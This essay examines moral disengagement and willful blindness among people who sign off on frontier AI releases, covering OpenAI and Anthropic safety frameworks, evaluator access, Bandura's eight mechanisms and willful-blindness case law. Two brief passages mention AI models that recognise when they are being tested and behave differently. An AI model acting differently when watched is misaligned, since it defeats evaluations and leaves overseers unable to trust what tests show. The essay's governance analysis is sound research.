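# Moral disengagement and willful blindness among people who approve AI releases

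## Who approves an AI release, and what the approval claims

Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people avoid condemning themselves while doing what their own standards forbid. In law, willful blindness means believing that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Courts often treat a willfully blind person as though they had known the fact. Both ideas apply wherever someone must approve something dangerous before it can go ahead, which now includes the release of a powerful AI system.

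A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model, tests it, and then decides whether the public, a few chosen customers or only its own staff may use it. The recorded decision is a sign-off. Both companies have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the risks the company tests for, the results that call for safeguards, and the people who decide. Developers wrote the early frameworks voluntarily. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation of its approach to the gravest risks.

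### Reviewers, evaluators and auditors

An internal reviewer is an employee, or a committee of employees, whose advice or approval is part of the release decision. Internal reviewers see the most of any reviewers, because they can read the full test results and the launch plan and can ask colleagues for more. They also answer to the executives whose launch they are reviewing. At OpenAI, executives appoint the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews each release, for one-year terms that the executives can renew. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a forum post from April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI did not name those members in the framework.

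Evaluators test what a system can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. Some work for the developer and pass their results to its internal reviewers, while others work for outside organisations. They typically give the system a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Outside evaluators answer to their own organisations and cannot stop a release. They see only what the developer gives them, for as long as the developer allows, though embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for a period, see more. NPR reports that no law requires developers to use outside evaluators, but the EU recommends that large developers do so.

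The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes three uses for outside assessments in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The assessor may confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, examining their design, or following the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. The assessor may check robustness by testing the same safety claim with methods of its own choosing or by attacking the safeguards directly. Or the assessor may supply expertise and extra staff that the developer lacks.

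These are quite different services, and a reader told only that "external experts tested the model" cannot know which of them took place. The Frontier Model Forum warns, for instance, that someone who reviews the design of a test will not catch a mistake made in running it. The Forum also holds that outside assessments complement a company's internal processes rather than replace them. On that view, an outside evaluator gives evidence to the people who decide and does not approve the release.

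The Forum's account does not cover auditing. An auditor is an outside party that checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover what the company calls "substantive outcomes", so the auditor could truthfully report that the company followed its procedures and still have no view on whether its models are dangerous. The audit also does not delay any release, because it reviews releases that have already happened.

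### One release, step by step

At OpenAI, the first decision is whether the framework applies. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and agents for internal use if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. If OpenAI judged a model to be below the danger threshold, versions that it has only compressed or fine-tuned ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect they are significantly more capable.

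Staff then run automated evaluations of the model's capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. They use a version that rarely refuses requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. "High" means a significant increase in the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means a new kind of route. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

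The Safety Advisory Group reads that report and can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts. For a model at High, a second document called the Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, which protections are meant to prevent it, and how well they work. The group can then recommend release, request more evidence, or judge the protections insufficient and propose changes.

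The group can only make a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. OpenAI says the executives can decide without the group's participation and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives and can call for reports, and the board may reverse a decision. By the time of the April 2025 forum post, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, was chairing that committee and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had left it. As a last step for major releases, OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of the testing, the results in each area and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

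At Anthropic, internal experts draft a full Risk Report every three to six months rather than for each launch. The report covers all the models in public use at the time and some internal ones, and colleagues criticise the draft. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis for a new model if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, together decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy or develop based on it. The procedure does not specify what happens if they disagree.

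Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose much of the risk, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Since version 3.2 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) dates to April 2026, the trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict can currently arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

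Both companies' policies also provide for approval well before public release. A model that can write software or attack networks may do damage while staff are testing or using it. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use, as well as for release, if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, names protections for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. A model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development, whatever the release plans. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed before. This deadline is for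 disclosure, and staff may already be using the model by then.

The people who approve a release can also help set the standard they apply. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and the executives decide on them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This overlap has already mattered at OpenAI, which in 2025 expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the rewriting was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, for cyberattack, and described the stronger safeguards it would need. OpenAI seems to have been revising the standard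 in the same few weeks that it was preparing the first case to be decided under it.

Responsibility for taking a model out of use is harder to trace than responsibility for releasing it. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made public. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, they found no named person or role with the power to pause or restrict a model, though someone inside a company may hold that power without public disclosure. They did find a named role that can put a model into temporary use before an audit ends, but none responsible for withdrawing it.

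### What the yes covers

Approving a release means something narrower than declaring the system safe. Approval under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns severe harm in three areas. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company deals with lesser harms by other means, and its legal framework has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may approve a model either because it is not capable enough to pose a risk of severe harm or because the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic, by contrast, commits to explaining whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. A model could pass on that ground while posing a risk that Anthropic itself considers significant, and the company promises to say so in such cases.

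Even a claim as limited as this can mislead, and it can do so in four ways that call for different remedies.

Sometimes nobody ran the test, or nobody finished it. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

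In other cases staff run a test that could not have found the problem. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. More recently, models have increasingly recognised when someone is testing them, and Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate them in such conditions. A release is unexamined if the relevant test was missing, cut short or unable to find the fault, even if the report is long.

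In other cases, reviewers explained away results that did show a danger. Some room for this is unavoidable, because tests sometimes give wrong results. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through a "holistic judgment" that considers how sound the test was. It says it has used that latitude cautiously, treating models as over the threshold when it could not rule the possibility out. The same latitude would let a tired or hopeful committee dismiss a true warning. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds, for AI that can do AI research, had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

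Finally, the executives may overrule reviewers who have plainly reported a danger. This can happen even if the test is sound and everyone has read it correctly, and the executives may be right. But OpenAI does not list the advisory group's recommendation among the things it commits to publish, although employees can ask for a summary, so an outsider might never learn that the reviewers had advised against the release.

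These differences matter for blame. A person who avoids a test because he expects bad news may be willfully blind. If he has read the bad news and signs anyway, he knew, and has to find some other way to live with his decision. Many other tests are missing for innocent reasons, because there was no time or nobody thought of them.

### What a sign-off is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much an approval depends on the review behind it. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, 100 of them are unsafe, and the reviewer approves every safe one. Only the share of unsafe systems that the reviewer stops varies.

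| Unsafe systems stopped | Unsafe systems approved | All systems approved | Unsafe share of approved systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 20% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

If a share *u* of systems is unsafe and the reviewer stops a share *s* of those, the unsafe share among approved systems is *u*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *us*). When *s* is zero, this equals *u*, and the approval gives the public no new information. All three reviewers issue the same certificate, whatever their value of *s*.

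A reviewer's record of approvals and refusals is limited evidence of how well they catch unsafe systems. The reviewer who stops 80% of unsafe systems still approves 92% of everything submitted, so if the cases are independent, the chance of approving ten in a row is about 43%. For the reviewer who stops 20%, it is about 82%. Ten approvals in a row are therefore weak evidence of a rubber stamp. Frequent refusals are also weak evidence of careful review, since a reviewer who refused 80% of all systems at random would leave the unsafe share among the approved ones at 10%.

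The table also shows why a bad outcome does not prove that the person who signed was at fault. If each of the three reviewers handles 1,000 systems, 200 unsafe ones reach the public, including 20 approved by the most careful reviewer. Those 20 approvals may have been thorough and honest, based on good tests that still missed something. Distinguishing them from the other 180 requires a record of what the reviewer looked at, what they could have looked at, and what they believed at the time.

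## The psychological theory of moral disengagement

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement addresses how people live with decisions such as approving a release after reading an alarming test result. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argued that adults mostly keep themselves from doing harm without any outside threat. They monitor their own conduct, judge it against their standards, and hold back from acts for which they expect to condemn themselves. But this self-restraint works only when something activates it, and people have many ways to avoid activating it.

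For this reason, Bandura thought that a person's stated values were a poor guide to conduct. He noted that adolescents who differ in delinquency may hold the same abstract moral values but differ in how easily they suspend them in a particular case. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) makes a similar complaint about the AI industry's codes of ethics, citing research in which ethical principles had no significant influence on technology developers' decisions.

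### Eight ways to suspend self-condemnation

Bandura listed eight mechanisms. Three change how a person sees the act, two hide the person's part in it, one deals with its effects, and two change how the person sees the victims. The quotations in the table are invented examples of how someone approving an AI release might express each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What the person does | Invented example |
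|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harmful act as serving a worthy purpose | "Every month we delay, patients go without the medicines this model could help find." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act or the harm an innocuous name | "The report notes some residual off-target behaviour." |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | "At least we tested ours. Our competitor barely bothers." |
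| Displacement of responsibility | Treats the act as an authority's decision | "I only advise. The chief executive decides." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the responsibility over a group | "Six teams signed this, and mine only looked at the cyber section." |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores, minimises or disbelieves the harm | "That was in a lab. Nobody will really use it that way." |
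| Dehumanisation | Regards the victims as less than human | "People who fall for these scams are hardly people at all." |
| Attribution of blame | Holds the victims or the circumstances responsible | "Any hospital that plugs this in without precautions deserves what it gets." |

Displacement of responsibility fits an approver's job closely. Bandura held that people will do things they would normally repudiate if a legitimate authority accepts responsibility for the effects. At OpenAI, the internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive accepts whatever risk remains. Making one person accountable is sensible for good reasons, but it also gives every reviewer below him a reason to feel that the outcome is somebody else's responsibility. Bandura thought disengagement was easiest for intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. He based this on an obedience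 experiment in which some participants only passed on the orders. A safety reviewer has more influence than those participants, because good advice can change the decision, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

Bandura also distinguished people's duty to their superiors from accountability for the effects of their actions. He wrote that the most useful functionaries have a strong sense of duty but feel no responsibility for the harm they cause. A disengaged reviewer could therefore be diligent, finishing every report on time and checking every figure, while believing that what happens after the release is not her responsibility.

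Diffusion of responsibility fits AI releases just as well. Bandura argued that once an organisation has divided a task into small routine jobs, people stop thinking about whether the whole is right and concentrate on doing their own part efficiently. An AI release is similarly divided among testers, report writers, a committee and an executive. Hagendorff thinks the complexity of AI makes this worse, since it is hard to tell whose work caused a given fault. Laboratory experiments on shared responsibility, including one of Bandura's, test the idea more directly.

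The consequences of a release are also unusually easy to disregard. Bandura observed that people find it easier to harm others when the suffering is out of sight and comes much later. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an authority told participants to give someone what they believed were painful electric shocks, fewer participants obeyed fully as the victim's pain became more evident. Someone approving an AI release sees no victim, and there may never be one. People who cannot ignore or minimise a harm may try to discredit the evidence for it. Approvers can easily do this because tests of AI systems do sometimes give wrong results, which also means that an approver who doubts a result may have a sound scientific reason rather than be evading it.

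An AI developer using advantageous comparison usually compares itself with a less careful rival. Bandura described a form of this that rests on judging that harmless alternatives would not work and that one's own harmful act will prevent more suffering than it causes. He called such calculations slippery. Nobody can measure a future threat, and people who already prefer a drastic option tend to judge the threat to be more serious. The argument "If we hold back, someone worse will get there first" has this form, though it may still be true. Anthropic permits a related argument about rivals' models, but requires extra approval if the case relies heavily on it.

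Moral justification and euphemism are common in most workplaces and need little adapting. Bandura believed that these two, together with advantageous comparison, were the most powerful set of mechanisms, because people who recast a harmful act as a noble one can take pride in it. His examples of euphemism include "energetic disassembly", the nuclear industry's term for an explosion.

Attribution of blame applies only partly to people who approve AI releases. After an AI disaster, they would probably blame the criminal who misused the model rather than the people he hurt. Bandura quotes a gun-industry executive who reasoned this way, saying that manufacturers design for "the good guys" and cannot control who ends up with the product. Dehumanisation hardly applies at all. Bandura's evidence for it comes from atrocities and laboratory studies, including one in which people chose harsher punishments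 for strangers described as animal-like. In each case there was a particular group to look down on, but someone approving a model usually has no idea who might be hurt, and the victims could include her own family.

Bandura's theory began as an explanation of atrocities, but he also meant it to cover ordinary business, and wrote about tobacco and gun companies. Approving an AI release is closer to these business cases, since the approver accepts a chance of harm rather than knowing, as an executioner does, that someone will die. Bandura's longest case is Terpil, an American arms dealer who supplied dictators. Terpil depended on respectable people to store the goods, obtain export licences or arrange the shipping, and each of them could regard the task as a normal day's work. In a 2016 book, Bandura extended the theory from individuals to whole social systems. *The suspension of morality in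 organisations* (Fida et al., 2024) likewise treats disengagement as something an organisation can have. It cites cases such as Facebook's tracking of users who had logged out, in which employees acted together and the company benefited.

### Measuring disengagement at work

Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, wanted a short questionnaire suitable for any adult. They tried out 74 statements on 454 employed people and eventually kept eight, one for each mechanism. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale. Two examples are that people should be excused for doing something questionable if an authority figure told them to, and that taking credit for someone else's ideas is no big deal. The average of the eight ratings is the person's propensity to disengage.

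They then compared these scores with several kinds of misconduct. The sample sizes below are the numbers recruited, and some people dropped out before the second stage.

| Participants | Misconduct measured | Correlation with the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 272 US undergraduates | Cheating, lying and stealing, self-reported a month later | 0.31 |
| 304 MBA students | Saying they would send a client a misleading fax at a boss's request | 0.23 |
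| 250 US undergraduates | Unfairly blaming a subordinate in an exercise, to save a bonus | 0.23 |
| 141 US employees | Unethical acts reported by a supervisor | 0.47 |
| The same employees | Unethical acts reported by a co-worker | 0.52 |

The fax exercise most resembles approving a release, because it puts a junior employee under pressure to issue a false statement. About 18% of the students said they would send the fax. The odds of giving that answer were roughly twice as high for each additional point on the disengagement scale (an odds ratio of 2.15, after controlling for moral reasoning and ethical outlook). At that ratio, an 18% chance becomes about 32% with a score one point higher.

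Across four studies of misconduct covering 857 people, Moore and colleagues calculated an average correlation of 0.36 between moral disengagement and misconduct, after correcting for measurement error. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person in the more disengaged half of a workforce has about a 62% chance of also being in the worse-behaved half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That difference matters across a large company, but it is too small to judge an individual reviewer by. Moore and colleagues suggested that their scale might be the strongest predictor of unethical conduct among known personality measures. Its range of uncertainty overlapped with that for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, so the ranking could change.

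Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) pooled the workplace research in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*. People who disengaged more also committed more misconduct, helped colleagues less, did their jobs worse and were more inclined to quit. The link with misconduct was about as strong when researchers measured disengagement in a specific situation as when they measured it as a lasting trait. Abusive bosses and office politics were strongly associated with more disengagement, while ethical leadership and fair treatment were only weakly associated with less. If that holds at an AI developer, removing an abusive manager might do more good than giving a speech on safety.

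Correlations like these have important limits here. The questionnaire measures whether people agree in general that small wrongs are excusable, not whether they use an excuse before a particular decision. A correlation also cannot show whether the attitude causes the behaviour, the behaviour causes the attitude, or something else causes both. An abusive boss, for instance, might make employees more cynical and also push them into misconduct. When the same person reports both the attitude and the behaviour, people who are frank about one may also be frank about the other. The supervisors' and co-workers' ratings reduce that last problem, although the employees chose which co-worker received the survey.

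The reported misconduct is also a poor match for an unsafe AI release. Supervisors and co-workers reported acts such as padding expense claims, stealing property and drinking at work, most of which hurt the employer, whereas an unsafe release would usually be meant to help the employer. *A Meta-Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro-Organisational Behaviour* is more relevant because it covers wrongdoing on the employer's behalf.

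That meta-analysis combined 410 studies with 140,808 participants. Moral disengagement helped to explain misconduct when the organisation put employees under stress, while identification with the organisation was the better explanation when employees felt drawn to it. A safety researcher who loves her company might therefore approve something she shouldn't because she is loyal, with little need to justify it to herself.

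### Excusing, believing and overlooking

Suppose three reviewers read that a model gave usable help with growing a dangerous pathogen in 3 of 20 test attempts. Anna thinks releasing the model would be wrong, but she tells herself that the decision belongs to the chief executive and approves the release. Ben badly wants the release to go ahead, so he searches the three attempts for flaws, finds some, and comes to believe that the model is safe. Clara sees that 15% is below the test plan's 20% limit and moves on without ever thinking that people could die.

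Only Anna is clearly disengaging. Ben's case is motivated reasoning, in which a person's wishes affect what evidence he looks for and how closely he examines it. Clara's is ethical fading, a term the psychologists Tenbrunsel and Messick used in 2004 for the way people can stop seeing a decision as a moral one.

Each of them needs a different remedy. Anna already knows enough, so another test would add little. She might stop if a rule made her sign the recommendation in her own name and write down whether she thinks the release is acceptable. Ben believes the release is acceptable, so he would sign happily. He needs someone with no stake in the launch to rerun the test, and a rule, set before the results arrive, for which attempts count. Clara might follow both rules and still not think about who could be hurt and how badly. She needs a form, or preferably a colleague, to make her consider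 this.

Real people don't fit these cases so neatly. Bandura counted disbelieving the evidence of harm as a kind of disengagement, so Ben's case is partly moral disengagement too. Ogunfowora and colleagues found that disengagement was linked to misconduct partly through lower moral awareness, which sounds more like Clara. Moore and colleagues suspected that disengagement often happens automatically, before any deliberation. A reviewer may also change over time, and Anna could become like Clara after enough releases. Bandura describes a prison guard who helped at 126 executions by strapping the prisoners' legs to the chair. At first the guard thought about it when he got home, but by the end it was "just another job" to him.

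### Does the excuse come before the act?

Critics can object that people do wrong for ordinary reasons, such as money or fear, and think of the excuse afterwards. The excuse would then explain how they live with having approved a release, but not why they approved it. Some evidence supports this order. Paciello, Fida and colleagues (2022), in *Withstanding Moral Disengagement*, studied how misconduct at work becomes routine and found that disengagement linked earlier misconduct to later misconduct.

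But the same finding also helps defend the theory, because an approver signs many releases and can reuse the excuse she found after one to justify the next. Disengagement might then help explain her tenth unsafe approval, even if the first needs some other explanation. Paciello and colleagues found, however, that past misconduct did not lead to more among people with high confidence in their ability to regulate their own moral conduct. Janardhanan and co-authors propose, in a conceptual model, that a role conflicting with someone's personal morality can lead to outrage as well as disengagement, depending on factors such as self-interest and the ethical climate at work.

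In the student studies by Moore and colleagues, participants filled in the disengagement scale before the researchers measured their conduct, in two cases a month before. This order rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the measured misconduct produced the measured attitude. Years of earlier misconduct could still have produced both.

The evidence on guilt fits the theory less well. If disengagement protects people from self-condemnation, those who do it should feel less guilty afterwards. Kacmar, Carlson and colleagues found roughly this among 226 employees, each matched with a colleague and a spouse. Disengagement removed guilt after some kinds of misconduct and reduced it after others. But in the much broader analysis by Ogunfowora and colleagues, people who disengaged more reported more guilt and shame after misconduct, although they had anticipated less guilt beforehand.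 Perhaps the excuses suppress guilt only until the act is over, or perhaps these people feel more guilt because they have done more wrong. In either case, an approver who feels remorse may still have disengaged when signing.

### Telling disengagement from honest disagreement

The hardest problem in applying the theory to AI is that many approvers sincerely think a release will do more good than harm, and some of them may be right. Moral disengagement, by definition, means acting against one's own standards. If a reviewer's standards permit a small risk of disaster for a large benefit, and she has weighed the two honestly, she is not morally disengaged when she approves the release. At Anthropic, whose policy calls for such a weighing, a reviewer who argues that the benefit justifies the risk is doing her job. If critics think her standards are terrible, they need to make a moral argument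 against them.

With eight mechanisms to choose from, it is also too easy to find one in whatever reason a person gives for a decision. An approver who says "we all agreed" can be read as diffusing responsibility, one who says "I relied on the experts" as displacing it, and one who says "the benefits are enormous" as offering a moral justification. Even a reviewer who blocks a useful medical model because "the threshold is the threshold" could be displacing responsibility for the patients who go without it. If every possible explanation counts as disengagement, the label can't distinguish people who have disengaged from people who haven't.

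The questionnaire does predict behaviour, and could have failed to, but this supports a general tendency to excuse oneself much better than it supports the list of eight mechanisms. Moore and colleagues found that answers about all eight could be treated as one overall score, and that their short sets of statements for single mechanisms were too unreliable to use separately. Ogunfowora and colleagues did find that euphemism had a stronger link with misconduct than moral justification or diffusion of responsibility, but warned that few studies were available for the comparison. So there is reasonable evidence that some people excuse themselves more than others, but little basis for diagnosing moral disengagement from a particular sentence in a meeting.

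A remark or document is stronger evidence of moral disengagement the more often disengaged people produce it compared with honestly mistaken people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the people who approve unsafe systems are disengaged and the rest are honestly mistaken. If 90% of the disengaged and 60% of the honest say "a rival would release it anyway", hearing someone say it raises the chance that they are disengaged only from 20% to 27%. If 30% of the disengaged but only 2% of the honest wrote privately that they thought the release was wrong, finding such a message raises the chance from 20% to 79%.

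Dated private records are therefore much better evidence than public explanations. The best evidence would be a note written before the sign-off, showing that the approver thought the release unacceptable by her own standards. It would also help to know what she had said would change her mind. If she set a limit in advance and found reasons to raise it once the model had crossed it, that change needs explaining, though she may be fooling herself, like Ben, rather than excusing herself, like Anna.

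A developer could learn more by experiment. It could give reviewers the same file under its own name and under a rival's, and see whether they demand better evidence from the rival. A difference would suggest loyalty or motivated reasoning. To look for displaced responsibility, it could tell half the reviewers that their names will appear on the decision and the other half that only the chief executive's will. The files could include some that independent experts consider safe and some they consider dangerous. If named reviewers approve fewer of the dangerous files and just as many of the safe ones, feeling responsible has probably improved their judgement. If they approve fewer of both, they may only be afraid of blame.

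A reviewer's choice of tests can also be evidence of what they believe. Someone who believes a model is safe usually has a reason to want the decisive test, because a good result would help persuade doubters. A reviewer who suspects the model is dangerous but wants to approve it anyway has a reason to avoid that test. Bandura saw this habit in people at the top of organisations, who arrange to stay uninformed and don't ask the obvious questions. A missing test proves little by itself, since reviewers also skip tests for lack of time or money. It is much more suspicious if the reviewer had time for the test but turned it down because they expected bad news.

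## The legal doctrine of willful blindness

A reviewer who turns down a test because she expects bad news can later say truthfully that she didn't know the model was dangerous. Courts have heard this defence for more than a century, often from smugglers and people who bought stolen goods, and have mostly rejected it. The US Supreme Court traced the history in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces. English judges had firmly established by the end of the nineteenth century that someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact can count as knowing it. In 1882 an American judge told a jury that nobody may deliberately ignore the evidence and then plead ignorance.

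Many laws punish people only for acting "knowingly", and prosecutors can use the doctrine of willful blindness to prove that a defendant did. Willful blindness is not an offence in itself, and no general American law makes it a crime to approve an unsafe AI system. A reviewer's willful blindness would therefore matter in court only under some other law that depends on what she knew, such as a law against knowingly giving the government false information.

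### A hidden compartment and a copied fryer

In the best-known American case, a man named Jewell drove into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment of his car. He said he hadn't known it was there. The jury could have thought he was lying, or that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to think it held marijuana, and avoided looking inside so that he would have an excuse if officers found the drugs. The trial judge told jurors they could convict him even if they believed the second account, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

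Judge Browning (1976), in *United States v. Jewell*, upheld the conviction for a majority of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He argued that deliberate ignorance and actual knowledge are equally culpable, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. He also worried that if only certainty counted as knowledge, drug traffickers would exploit the loophole, and many couriers could truthfully testify that they weren't sure what they were carrying.

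The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, has a simpler rule. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he avoided finding out. Anthony Kennedy, one of four dissenting judges in Jewell's case, preferred this definition and thought the trial judge had left out both the high probability requirement and the exception for actual belief. He described a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he realises that it very probably contains drugs.

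The Ninth Circuit's standard *Deliberate Ignorance* instruction, available to judges in the western states, now addresses much of Kennedy's complaint. It requires jurors to find both that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and that he deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not find that he knew the fact if he actually believed the opposite or was merely careless or foolish. The exception for actual belief would protect Ben, the reviewer in the earlier example who searched alarming results for flaws and came to believe, perhaps through poor reasoning, that the model was safe.

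*Global-Tech* was a civil dispute between manufacturers. The French firm SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought one, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and sold its version to the American company Sunbeam. The fryer it copied had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha's chief executive held many US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack these markings. Pentalpha also hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

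The Supreme Court held that a jury could find willful blindness on these facts. Justice Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, said the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. Alito thought this test was too weak because a known risk need not be a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without making any effort to stay ignorant.

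Alito could think of no motive for keeping Pentalpha's lawyer uninformed except to prepare a "claim of plausible deniability". An AI developer could do something similar by hiring an outside evaluator and withholding the one fact that would help the evaluator find the problem, for example that an earlier version had behaved differently when it recognised a test. The evaluator would honestly report that nothing was wrong, and the developer could cite the report. If a court found that the developer had misled its evaluator in this way, the favourable report could become evidence against the developer.

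### How recklessness and negligence differ

Alito wanted to keep willful blindness clearly distinct from recklessness and negligence. The table applies each standard to someone who approves a model that can in fact break into hospital networks.

| State of mind | What the approver believes | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model can break into hospital networks | Approves it |
| Willful blindness | It very probably can | Avoids confirming this, then approves it |
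| Recklessness | There is a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it can | Approves it anyway |
| Negligence | She hasn't noticed a risk that a reasonable reviewer would have noticed | Approves it |

The requirement of a high probability fits AI poorly, because many of the gravest worries are about unlikely but enormous disasters. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that releasing a model will lead to 1,000 deaths, turns down an easy test that would settle the matter, and approves the release. By her own estimate, the expected toll is 50 deaths. But 5% isn't a high probability, so she isn't willfully blind to the danger, however determined she was not to learn about it. Recklessness describes her better, because a court deciding whether a risk was substantial and unjustifiable can consider how bad the harm would be and how easy it would have been to check.

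Whether a reviewer is willfully blind also depends heavily on which fact a court asks about. She may think a disaster is unlikely but be almost sure that a particular safeguard doesn't work. She could then be willfully blind to the broken safeguard but not to the disaster.

Even recklessness is hard to prove against a company. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes how Indiana prosecuted Ford over a Pinto fuel-tank fire that killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the design flaw and chosen to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but found no basis for charging the company or its engineers. A California jury did convict Marjorie Knoller of murder when her dogs killed a neighbour,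 although what she had to have known was disputed on appeal. The dogs had been involved in about 30 earlier incidents, and several people had warned her. An approver who has received specific, repeated warnings probably faces more legal danger than one who knows only that AI can be harmful.

Criminals may also misuse a model after its release. To charge the approver as an accomplice, prosecutors would generally have to show that she meant to help the crime, not just that she knew someone might misuse the model. Just Security gives the example of FedEx, which prosecutors accused of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings. The prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

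### Three approvers and the evidence against them

Three hypothetical developers each have a model that can break into hospital networks. A full test for this ability takes four days. At each company, a reviewer approves the release without the full results and signs a statement to a government agency that the model has no such ability. The law punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false statement of this kind.

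Dora has seen an earlier version of the model break in on 7 of 10 attempts. She writes to a colleague that the new version will certainly break in too and that the launch will be in trouble once the result is on paper. Then she cancels the test and signs a statement that the model is harmless. She meets both requirements in *Global-Tech*, and her message is evidence of what she believed and why she acted. Without it, prosecutors would have to infer her belief and motive from whether she had read the earlier results, how much the test would have cost, and the reason she gave at the time for cancelling it. Her lawyers would look for an innocent reason, such as a fault in the test environment. They would have a good defence if she had skipped the test because she had already decided to treat the model as dangerous, as OpenAI says it has done when it could not rule a danger out, but her signed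 statement said the model was harmless.

Emil never thought of testing for network attacks. He isn't willfully blind, because he neither suspected a problem nor avoided learning about one. He may be negligent, and a court deciding that would want to know what other developers test for and what his company's safety framework required. His position would be much worse if a colleague had shown him the earlier results and proposed the test, and he had asked her not to put such things in writing.

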